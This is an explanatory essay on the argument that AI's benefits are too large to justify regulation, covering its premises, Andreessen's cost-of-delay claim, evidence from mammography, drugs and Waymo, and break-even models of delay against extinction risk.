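# The argument that transformative AI is too valuable to regulate

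## What the argument says and which rules it is used against

AI developers, their investors and allied officials often argue that the expected benefits of artificial intelligence are so large that rules which slow or burden developers would do more harm than good. Versions of the argument appear in testimony to Congress, company blog posts and investors' essays. Proponents use it to oppose measures ranging from licensing schemes to copyright limits on the text and images in training data.

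### Two terms

The phrase "transformative AI" has a strict sense and a loose one. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the strict sense as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor. Or it could take the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centered technology powerful enough to drive the change itself. The inclusion of weapons shows that the definition depends on the size of the change, whether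 or not the change is good.

People loosely call AI transformative when it alters how firms work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. Speakers often move between the two senses. Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that AI might bring "explosive" economic growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) also cited an AI tool that had helped Ohio strike 2.2 million words from its regulations. The Ohio tool's work is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence for explosive growth.

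A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety disclosures, legally defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the law's heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

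Computing power is one way to mark the frontier, and the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. Another is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written for the AI company Anthropic, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

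### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. The benefits of AI are very large.
2. This rule would delay or shrink them.
3. The harm the rule prevents is smaller, or people can deal with it later.
4. So legislators should drop the rule or weaken it.

Supporters of regulation often accept the first premise, that AI could be very valuable. California's legislators opened SB 53 with a finding that AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and then imposed duties on AI developers. These positions are consistent because a large benefit alone isn't enough to judge whether a particular rule is justified.

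Let B be the expected benefits of AI without the rule and H the expected harm. Suppose the rule reduces the benefits by a share d and the harm by a share r. The argument succeeds only if dB is greater than rH. Suppose also that B is a hundred times as large as H, which favors the argument, and that the rule prevents a fifth of the harm. If the rule removes a thousandth of the benefits, the loss is 0.1H and the gain is 0.2H, so the rule is worth having. If it removes a hundredth, the loss is H, so the rule is a bad one. Both sides could therefore agree on B and H but disagree about the rule because they estimate d differently.

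So the argument depends mainly on the second and third premises, and both need evidence about the rule in question. The share d might even be negative. In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned against halting AI development but also argued that businesses and consumers will hesitate to adopt AI systems they do not trust. If he is right, a rule that raises trust could bring some benefits sooner.

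The third premise contains two claims that speakers tend to conflate, that the harm is small and that it can be dealt with later. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", made the first claim in September 2026, when he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Thierer (2014) made the second in *Permissionless Innovation*, writing that problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later".

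Waiting is reasonable for harms that appear gradually and are reversible. It is harder to justify for the harms SB 53 addresses, which are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. The first premise is also in some tension with the claim that the harm is small. Someone who expects AI to match human scientists needs to explain why that ability would not also help a weapon-maker.

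### Four versions

The cost-of-delay argument is that a rule postponing AI's benefits sacrifices the lives they would have saved or the wealth they would have created in the meantime. Thierer gave an early and strong form of it in his 2014 book, writing that if fear of the worst guides policy, "best-case scenarios will never come about". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has since described the loss in terms of lives.

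The race argument is that domestic rules give a rival country, usually China, the lead in AI. "If fear-based policies impede America's AI development and diffusion, then China wins," Thierer told Congress. This version also bears on the third premise, since a domestic rule may not prevent a harm if a rival builds the same system anyway. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. With such an estimate, one can at least ask how many of those months a particular rule, such as the White House order on testing models before release, would use up.

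According to the economic-dependence argument, growth, investment or tax revenue now depends so heavily on AI that regulating it endangers the economy. Thierer came close to this argument when he said that "it is essential that we do not undermine innovation and investment", though he was speaking of technology's part in national strength generally. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe a fuller version without making it themselves. They write that as investment soars and AI drives short-term growth, betting against it can look unpatriotic or foolish, and people who urge caution are no longer heard. The economic-dependence argument would apply even if AI never became transformative, because it concerns money already being spent.

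The workability argument is that a rule is premature, too vague or technically impossible to follow, whatever its aim. David van Weel, a NATO official, said at a London conference in 2023 that if governments regulated AI as it then stood, "in two years' time it will be obsolete and probably inhibit innovation" (Taylor 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). But in the same remarks he called for governments to regulate quickly and keep their rules up to date.

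Speakers rarely separate these versions of the argument. At the same conference, Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, said that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and that if they make innovation too difficult, Britain will come to depend on China and grow weaker economically. His remarks combine the workability and race versions with an economic warning, so answering one part does not answer the others.

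### The kinds of rule

The argument is used mostly against five kinds of restriction. They impose burdens in different ways, so the second premise is much easier to defend for some than for others.

| Kind of rule | What a developer must do | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get official permission before training or releasing a model | Work stops until permission arrives |
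| Pre-release testing | Submit a model to examination for dangers, by its own staff, a third party or a government | Release waits for the results |
| Liability | Pay for harm the model causes | Damages, insurance and extra caution |
| Transparency duties | Publish safety plans and assessments, report incidents | Staff time and disclosure |
| Limits on training data | Leave out or pay for protected material | Dearer or poorer data |

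The cost-of-delay argument applies best to licensing and poorly to transparency duties. Under SB 53, a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so that duty adds no waiting period. The developer may redact trade secrets. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law does not make developers liable for downstream harm.

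Even so, the bill's backers weakened it as it moved through the legislature. To meet opponents' concerns, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The argument supports weakening rules as well as blocking them, and weakening is less noticeable.

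### Where the argument comes from

American officials made much the same argument about the internet. On July 1, 1997, the Clinton White House released its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the work of 18 federal agencies under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. The framework forecast that internet commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, but said that for this to happen, governments "must adopt a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach". The White House named licensing among the rules it feared, and expected technology-specific rules to be out of date before they took effect. Magaziner called the document a commitment by government not to act, according to the law-firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

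The Framework limited this commitment by accepting government action to protect privacy and intellectual property, prevent fraud and ensure competition. It also expressed doubt that the market and self-regulation would be enough for electronic payments in the long run.

Carvão and colleagues report that, in the AI debate, advocates of a hands-off approach credit 1990s policies with creating modern electronic commerce, while advocates of precaution blame the light regulation of social media for a mental health crisis and damage to democracy. This history cannot show which side is right, because no one can observe the same decades under stricter rules. It does show that a new industry can flourish without much regulation. If the advocates of precaution are right about social media, it also shows that delayed regulation can come after a technology already has billions of users.

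Thierer turned the internet experience into a general doctrine, "permissionless innovation". He did the most to spread the term, though, as the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs the Precautionary Principle* notes, he did not coin it. He defined it to mean that governments should permit experiments with new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. He contrasted this burden of proof on whoever wants a rule with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first show that their inventions are harmless.

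His best historical example is the internet. Its users could not use it for commerce until 1989, and he argues that people could see what the ban had prevented only after it ended and online business took off. This is a fair point about hidden losses, and it applies to any rule that keeps products from appearing. But the doctrine makes an exception for serious harm, and AI companies hold much of the evidence needed to show such harm, so a developer that demands proof of danger while resisting transparency duties makes that proof harder to assemble.

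The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase of his that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

Opponents of an AI rule can use the first half of the dilemma, which the workability argument largely relies on. The second half gives supporters an answer to the promise to deal with harms later. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that later control fails partly because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it. The economic-dependence argument is close to an admission of this, since if an economy already depends on AI too much to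 regulate it, the time for easy correction has passed. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted decisions people could reverse, with several technical options kept open so that no one came to depend on a single one. He did not conclude that governments should always act early or always wait.

### Opposing all rules, one rule, or asking for another

Companies have also said something close to the reverse of the argument. Walker wrote for Google in May 2023 that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Google (2020) had already used the first half of that line. Walker also warned in the 2023 post that a halt would mean missing AI's benefits and falling behind those who embraced it. These positions are consistent, because he used the cost-of-delay and race arguments only against a halt and asked for "proportional, risk-based regulation" instead.

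Opposition to all rules is rarer than the rhetoric suggests. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on a blog sympathetic to the idea, says that most people who use the term "permissionless innovation" mean something like "don't rush to regulate" and seldom call for abolishing any law. Thierer's testimony fits that description. He asked Congress to place a moratorium on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes, and to preempt burdensome state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. He also accepted targeted remedies where existing law left gaps.

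The investor Elad Gil took a "not yet" position on regulating AI in September 2023, although he thinks AI endangers human existence over the span of decades. He argued that regulating it then would drive development abroad and favor the largest companies, a worry related to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they govern. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to ‘stifle innovation’*, contrasted his essay with a Senate forum held the week before, where every executive present raised a hand when asked whether government needed to regulate AI. She concluded that the industry would really prefer not to be regulated. The contrast reveals something about the industry's mood, but the people she quotes against regulation are mainly investors and the head of a smaller AI company, so it doesn't show that the executives at the forum were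 insincere.

Most statements by large companies oppose one rule or ask for a different one. In June 2024, as state legislators from Connecticut to California put forward AI bills, Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, repeated Google's line and pointed to five bills in Congress as a better path. One of his principles concerned copyright, and the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024) welcomed his support for machine-readable signals that let a website keep its data out of AI training. A request for a different rule calls for comparing the two rules by how much more benefit one preserves than the other, and how much less harm it prevents. The total value of AI doesn't affect that comparison.

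Thierer and Sacks differ on liability. Thierer wanted Congress to block new liability schemes for AI. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline developers instead of a system of official approval. Damages come after an injury, so his preference still depends on the third premise. For the worst harms, the threat of a lawsuit has to be enough to make developers careful beforehand.

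## Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI costs lives

The best-known cost-of-delay argument comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, with Ben Horowitz. He made it in two essays in 2023, when proposals to slow AI were reaching politicians. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, but Congress enacted neither proposal.

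### The two essays

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children". He expected AI to give every child a patient tutor, speed up growth, reduce deaths in war, and eventually cure all diseases. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

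He then considered five feared harms. He dismissed the fears that AI would kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He answered that the bad uses are already crimes and that governments should use AI to defend against them. This answer is more convincing for bank theft than for biological weapons, both of which he listed, because nobody knows whether defenses against a biological weapon would be ready before the weapon was.

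Andreessen closed the essay by calling Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. He proposed that companies large and small build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

Deaths became central in Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which named car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. He wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was "prevented from existing".

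The argument linking those two sentences has three steps. First, some future AI would have prevented a death. Second, somebody slowed AI down, so the system did not exist in time. Third, that person is responsible for the death in the way a murderer is. The first step is plausible for AI as a whole. The second is a factual claim that may hold for some rules and not others. The third does not follow from the first two, because murder involves an intention to kill, and both law and common morality distinguish killing from failing to save. Without that distinction, an investor who backs a photo app when he could have backed a malaria vaccine would also be a murderer.

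The standard would also have to count people who die because a company released an AI too early. A commentary in Fortune (2023) made this point, citing the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end". It also questioned whether anybody was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The open letter of March did not call for one, as it concerned only systems beyond GPT-4.

404 Media, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that Andreessen had called AI regulation a form of murder. He wrote "deceleration", not "regulation", so his claim doesn't cover a rule that slows nothing. But the headline was nearly accurate, because he also listed "risk management", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle among the names of a campaign "against technology and against life".

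Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen, who also had a seat at Schumer's AI forum eight days after the manifesto appeared.

### His firm's stake

Andreessen Horowitz makes money when the companies it invests in grow, and many of them build AI. Andreessen was open about this. He ended the June essay by calling AI engineers heroes and saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back as many of them as we can". The firm later also put money into election campaigns over AI regulation.

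Andreessen used two terms from economics to divide supporters of AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely fear disaster, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the restrictions. He counted as Bootleggers both AI executives who want rules that shut out competitors and researchers whose salaries depend on alarm about AI. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of the essay, pointed out that Andreessen himself earns more the more AI succeeds.

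Andreessen's financial interest in AI does not make his claim false, and he himself wrote that impugning motives isn't enough. He also defended his position in the manifesto by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create, so nearly all of the gain goes to everyone else. But the figure is an average over past innovations, and he used it only to compare shares of the benefit. It does not show how the harms of a new technology are divided between investors and the public, and an investor's judgment is most likely to be biased on that question.

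### Curing cancer and antitrust law

By April 2024 large companies were making a milder form of the claim. Executives from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google told an audience in Washington that AI could help cure cancer, ease energy shortages and reduce poverty if regulators did not interfere, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). Kent Walker of Google compared AI tools to the mRNA technology behind Covid-19 vaccines and warned regulators not to "fight the last war".

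These regulators mostly enforced antitrust law. The event took place alongside the world's largest antitrust conference, and most of the regulatory questions that industry representatives raised that week concerned competition. Fewer concerned copyright, misinformation or energy. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, replied that companies had tried to "dazzle" policymakers and that AI was not exempt from the laws against collusion, monopolization and fraud. Her British counterpart, Sarah Cardell, worried about an "interconnected web" of partnerships between the largest technology firms and AI startups.

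According to Bloomberg, nobody at the event explained how an antitrust case would delay a cancer treatment. A merger review may slow a deal, and large firms do pay for expensive research. But competition could just as well bring treatments sooner, and Andreessen himself insisted in his June essay that big AI companies should not be allowed to form a protected cartel.

Two months later, when Thierer asked Congress for a moratorium on new AI rules, he attached a long list of medical benefits to his testimony. The list had more substance than the April speeches. He described software that finds heart disease in an MRI scan in 20 seconds (a doctor needs 13 minutes or more), systems that warn of sepsis, and programs that match kidney donors with patients. Each of these tools works on one problem, and they were reaching patients through a regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which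 he noted had been approving more devices of this kind.

### Benefits that have arrived

Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, AI software scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas, and in most cases only one radiologist then read it. Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the software cut their reading workload by 44%.

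The trial did not measure deaths. Its closest measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common with the software, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Earlier detection probably saves some lives. People expect it to because, as Demsas (2026) explains in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, nearly all patients with localized breast cancer live at least five years, but only about a third do once it has spread. Those percentages overstate the gain because the five years start at diagnosis, so finding a cancer earlier lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same day.

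In Europe, software like this needs certification as a medical device, and a trial needs ethical approval, but most of the time went to running the trial. The investigators enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and then had to follow them for two years to see which cancers the screening had missed.

Drugs are further behind. In the summer of 2026 Transformer, a publication on AI, found no drug on the market that its makers had labelled as AI-discovered, although companies and investors had put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Some candidates have done well in human trials. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained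 an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had only 71 patients split among four groups, so the result is a good reason to run a larger trial but not strong evidence that the drug works.

Supporters of AI have also credited it with a cancer vaccine from Moderna that made headlines that summer. Its developers used machine learning, but human trials had begun by September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and laboratory work had started years earlier. Transformer attributes the slow pace to the time that biological processes take in cells, mice and patients. Doctors have to wait five years, for example, to learn whether a treatment keeps people in remission that long.

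Driverless cars are the strongest evidence for Andreessen's claim, and he listed car crashes first among the deaths AI could prevent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) compared the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death, though the second figure is based on few crashes. The researchers work for Waymo, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal and took the company's crash data from reports that federal regulators require. American roads see about one death for every 80 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles are too few to measure deaths directly. But roughly 40,000 people die on those roads each year, and even half of this improvement nationwide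 would save more lives than any other use of AI so far.

Permit requirements did affect when driverless rides became available. Waymo opened them to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, under Arizona's light rules. California required permits from two agencies, and Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until the second agency approved it in August 2023. Waymo spent some of the nearly three years between those dates learning to drive in a harder city, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to the permits.

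The same permits let California treat companies differently. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, while Waymo kept operating. Since then Waymo has had to map each new city and equip and maintain enough cars to serve it, which takes time regardless of regulation.

### Which rules would have slowed them

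None of these benefits depended on a frontier model. The mammography software, Insilico's design tools and Waymo's driving system each do one kind of job, and the rules for medical devices, drugs and vehicles governed them. A licensing scheme for the most capable general-purpose models would not have applied to any of the three, nor would the pause that the open letter requested or California's SB 53. But Andreessen's argument about delay has real evidence behind it when applied to a law covering every use of AI in medicine or transport.

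Demsas separates three things that people in the industry mean by curing cancer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps chemists look for drugs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and methods to make a vaccine for his dog's tumor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, means models that build better models until one can solve almost anything. Rules on frontier developers would not affect AlphaFold but could slow progress on the other two, so AlphaFold's successes are weak evidence of how much harm such rules would do.

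AlphaFold's success also depended on unusual conditions. As Transformer explains, biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures by hand and collecting them in one clean database, and they already knew how to check an answer. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, with no comparable database. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reported in March that Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, found AI "not particularly good" at biology or chemistry problems. He was judging the models of early 2026, and newer models are better.

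### The best reply on Andreessen's side

A defender of Andreessen can accept all of this and answer that past successes don't show how a delay would affect future research. A general model that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments helps every laboratory at once. If the next decade's progress comes from such models, delaying them delays progress on cancer, heart disease and everything else. About 188,000 people die of cancer every week, so even a small acceleration would matter a great deal.

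How much a delay to a new model delays research depends on how much the model would speed up the work. If the model would double the speed of a stage of research and a rule holds it back for six months, researchers make half as much progress in that time as they would have made with it, so they lose three months. They would lose close to six months only if the model made them many times faster. A drug already in a long clinical trial would lose almost no time.

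Better models could help even if trials never get faster. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* says that about 95% of cancer drugs fail. Its author works at Noetik, a company that uses AI to predict which patients will respond to a drug. Cutting the failure rate to 70% would produce six times as many successes from the same number of trials. This seems to me the most credible route to a large medical gain, but it supports Andreessen's claim less than it first appears to, because Noetik's models are specialized and trained on tumors.

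Drug regulators have reason to be too slow. If they approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families complain, but if they approve a good drug two years late, the deaths in the meantime look like ordinary deaths from the disease. Andreessen is right that a fair accounting would include these deaths.

But they are mainly an argument about how governments approve medicines. Walker's comparison with Covid-19 vaccines shows why. Moderna and government scientists settled the design of their vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the FDA authorized it that December. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all the time in between, so a more intelligent designer could have saved at most a few days.

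Amodei similarly wants regulators to fast-track drugs that look very good, since he expects AI to produce many of them. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, objects that proving a drug works takes just as long when the drug is more likely to work. She wants more early trials in people, and faster ones. Both want earlier measures of success, such as a blood test that reliably predicts survival. Either reform could save lives without changing the rules on frontier developers.

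Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, goes further, saying that Silicon Valley's repeated failures in healthcare suggest a "systemic misunderstanding of what's actually limiting medical progress", a line the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes with approval. Her institute organized the 2023 letter, so she isn't neutral either. An introduction to her interview in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) puts the opposing claim about as strongly as anyone has. It says that whoever slows superintelligent AI is "essentially letting people die" if the technology really can cure cancer, which is the point the two sides dispute.

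### Emma Pierson's essay

Emma Pierson, who teaches AI at Berkeley, argued for slowing AI even though she carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, appeared in The Atlantic on June 21, 2026. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35, and her mother had breast cancer at 45. Amodei, who was once Pierson's mentor, predicted in 2024 that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%. Pierson nevertheless admitted that she hoped OpenAI's next big model would disappoint.

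She thinks this partly because she doubts a cure for cancer is near. AI advances fastest where it can practice without limit and get immediate feedback, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Cancer data come from slow experiments and from patients, on whom nobody may experiment freely. She also thinks researchers have barely begun to use the AI they have. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyze medical data and now describe what they want in plain English, and one had just made a medical discovery with AI's help. This is good evidence that general models speed up research, which gives Andreessen's side some support. It also suggests that researchers would still have plenty to do with existing models if frontier development slowed.

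Her main reason is that powerful AI will change much more than medicine, and that institutions aren't ready for it. She pointed to Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company at first blocked the model from answering most basic questions in biology because it feared that someone might use it to make biological weapons. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut it down altogether.

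Pierson told this story to show unreadiness, but it is also the clearest example in the dispute of a frontier restriction that got in the way of cancer research. She said the block made Fable 5 far less useful for such research than earlier, weaker models. Anthropic imposed the block voluntarily and called it temporary. Scientists could still use the older models in the meantime, so the block did real but probably small harm. A permanent block of the same kind would be much harder to defend.

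By the manifesto's standard, the delay Pierson hopes for would be a form of murder, and she might be one of the victims. She wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure", even if it meant losing her fertility. But she can make that choice only for herself. Someone with advanced cancer today may want AI to progress as fast as possible, and a slowdown would take that choice away. A company that releases a dangerous model also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and most of them do not have cancer.

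Amodei conceded part of her case that summer. In posts that Transformer quotes, he wrote that most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer "deceptive". He added that the industry, including his own company, had not yet delivered on its big promises to benefit the world, and he thought the remedy was to actually cure cancer.

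## Calculations of what a delay would cost

Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, but he didn't estimate how many. Without an estimate, nobody can compare the harm of a year's delay with the danger it might reduce. A one-line calculation gives a rough comparison for people alive today. Two economic models and a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom go further, and their results differ largely because they make different assumptions about how AI will affect human health.

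### A break-even formula

Suppose a rule postpones AI's benefits by d years and in exchange lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp. Let N be the world's population, D the number of people who die each year, and m the share of those deaths that AI would avert once its benefits arrive. On average, the rule saves Δp × N people from the catastrophe and loses d × m × D people to ordinary causes. If every life counts the same, the delay is worth it when

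Δp × N > d × m × D

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which makes D about 62 million a year. N, the world's population, is about 8.2 billion. If AI would avert half of all deaths and the rule delays it by one year, 31 million people die whom AI would have saved. That is 0.38% of N, so the rule has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points to break even.

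Half of all deaths is a generous assumption. Cancer causes about a sixth of them, so if AI cured every cancer and did nothing else for health, a one-year delay would break even at about 0.12 points. The threshold rises in proportion to both m and d:

| Delay in benefits | AI averts 1% of deaths | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002 points | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1 year | 0.008 points | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
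| 10 years | 0.08 points | 0.76 | 3.8 | 7.6 |

People can reasonably disagree about m by a factor of a hundred, so m usually has the largest effect on the answer. The delay, d, is easier to estimate, but it has to measure the delay in benefits, which is often shorter than the delay in releasing a model.

The formula supports the argument against delay most strongly when the delay is long. If an AI would avert half of all deaths, halting it for ten years would lead to 310 million deaths that it would have averted, and the halt would have to cut the risk by 3.8 percentage points to be justified. For three months of testing the same AI, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

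A reduction of 0.4 points is harder to achieve when the initial risk is smaller. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. If that is right, a rule that delays AI by a year has to remove about one twenty-fifth of the risk to be justified. If the true risk is 1%, the rule has to remove more than a third of it. If the risk is below 0.38%, no rule could justify a year's delay on these assumptions, even by removing the risk entirely. Someone who thinks AI will avert half of all deaths and is almost certainly safe can therefore consistently oppose the delay. But nobody can measure such probabilities to a fraction of a point, so the formula is mainly useful for showing what a person has to believe to support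 or oppose a rule.

### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omissions exaggerate the harm of delay. The formula counts lives and ignores how many years each person loses. A catastrophe would kill people of every age, while most people who die in an ordinary year are old. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. If people saved by AI typically lived ten more years, the break-even point would fall to a quarter of its value, or about 0.1 points. This correction disappears if AI stops aging altogether, because people would then lose centuries of life whether they died in a catastrophe or because of the delay.

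The formula also leaves out everyone not yet born, and it counts only a catastrophe that kills everyone. A rule might prevent fraud, or a biological attack that kills a million people, but Δp includes neither benefit. For rules that cause no delay, such as SB 53's reporting duty, d is zero, so any reduction in risk is enough to pass the test.

Other omitted factors strengthen the case against regulation. The formula ignores the wealth and comfort that AI might bring, which a delay would also postpone. And Δp could be negative if a rule moves development to a less careful country or company, in which case the delay both loses lives and increases the danger.

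### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth.

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. To determine when society should stop, Jones compares the growth from one more year with the value of the lives it puts at risk. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Continuing is worthwhile as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten.

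The ratio rises as people get richer. Another dollar matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying, so eventually they should stop. How soon depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures it with a number, γ.

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The ratio then reaches ten only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the yearly risks have added up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. In the model, that risk is worth taking. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years.

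Doubling the yearly risk to 2% changes the result. Growth divided by risk is then five, which is below six, so society should never start, whichever of the three values γ takes. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up". The recommendation therefore deserves little confidence, because it depends on a number that nobody knows.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble, taken at the moment society adopts AI. He calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

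| What AI brings if all goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates fall by half | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, with γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because people are already close to the ceiling on utility. Jones finds the result for γ close to 1 unappealing because it implies that society should accept almost any risk short of certain death to become infinitely rich. Much of the economic literature also uses values above 1.

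In the bottom row, Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. When γ is 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. Health matters so much because longer life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does, and because it is in "the same units" as the risk, since both concern the chance of being alive.

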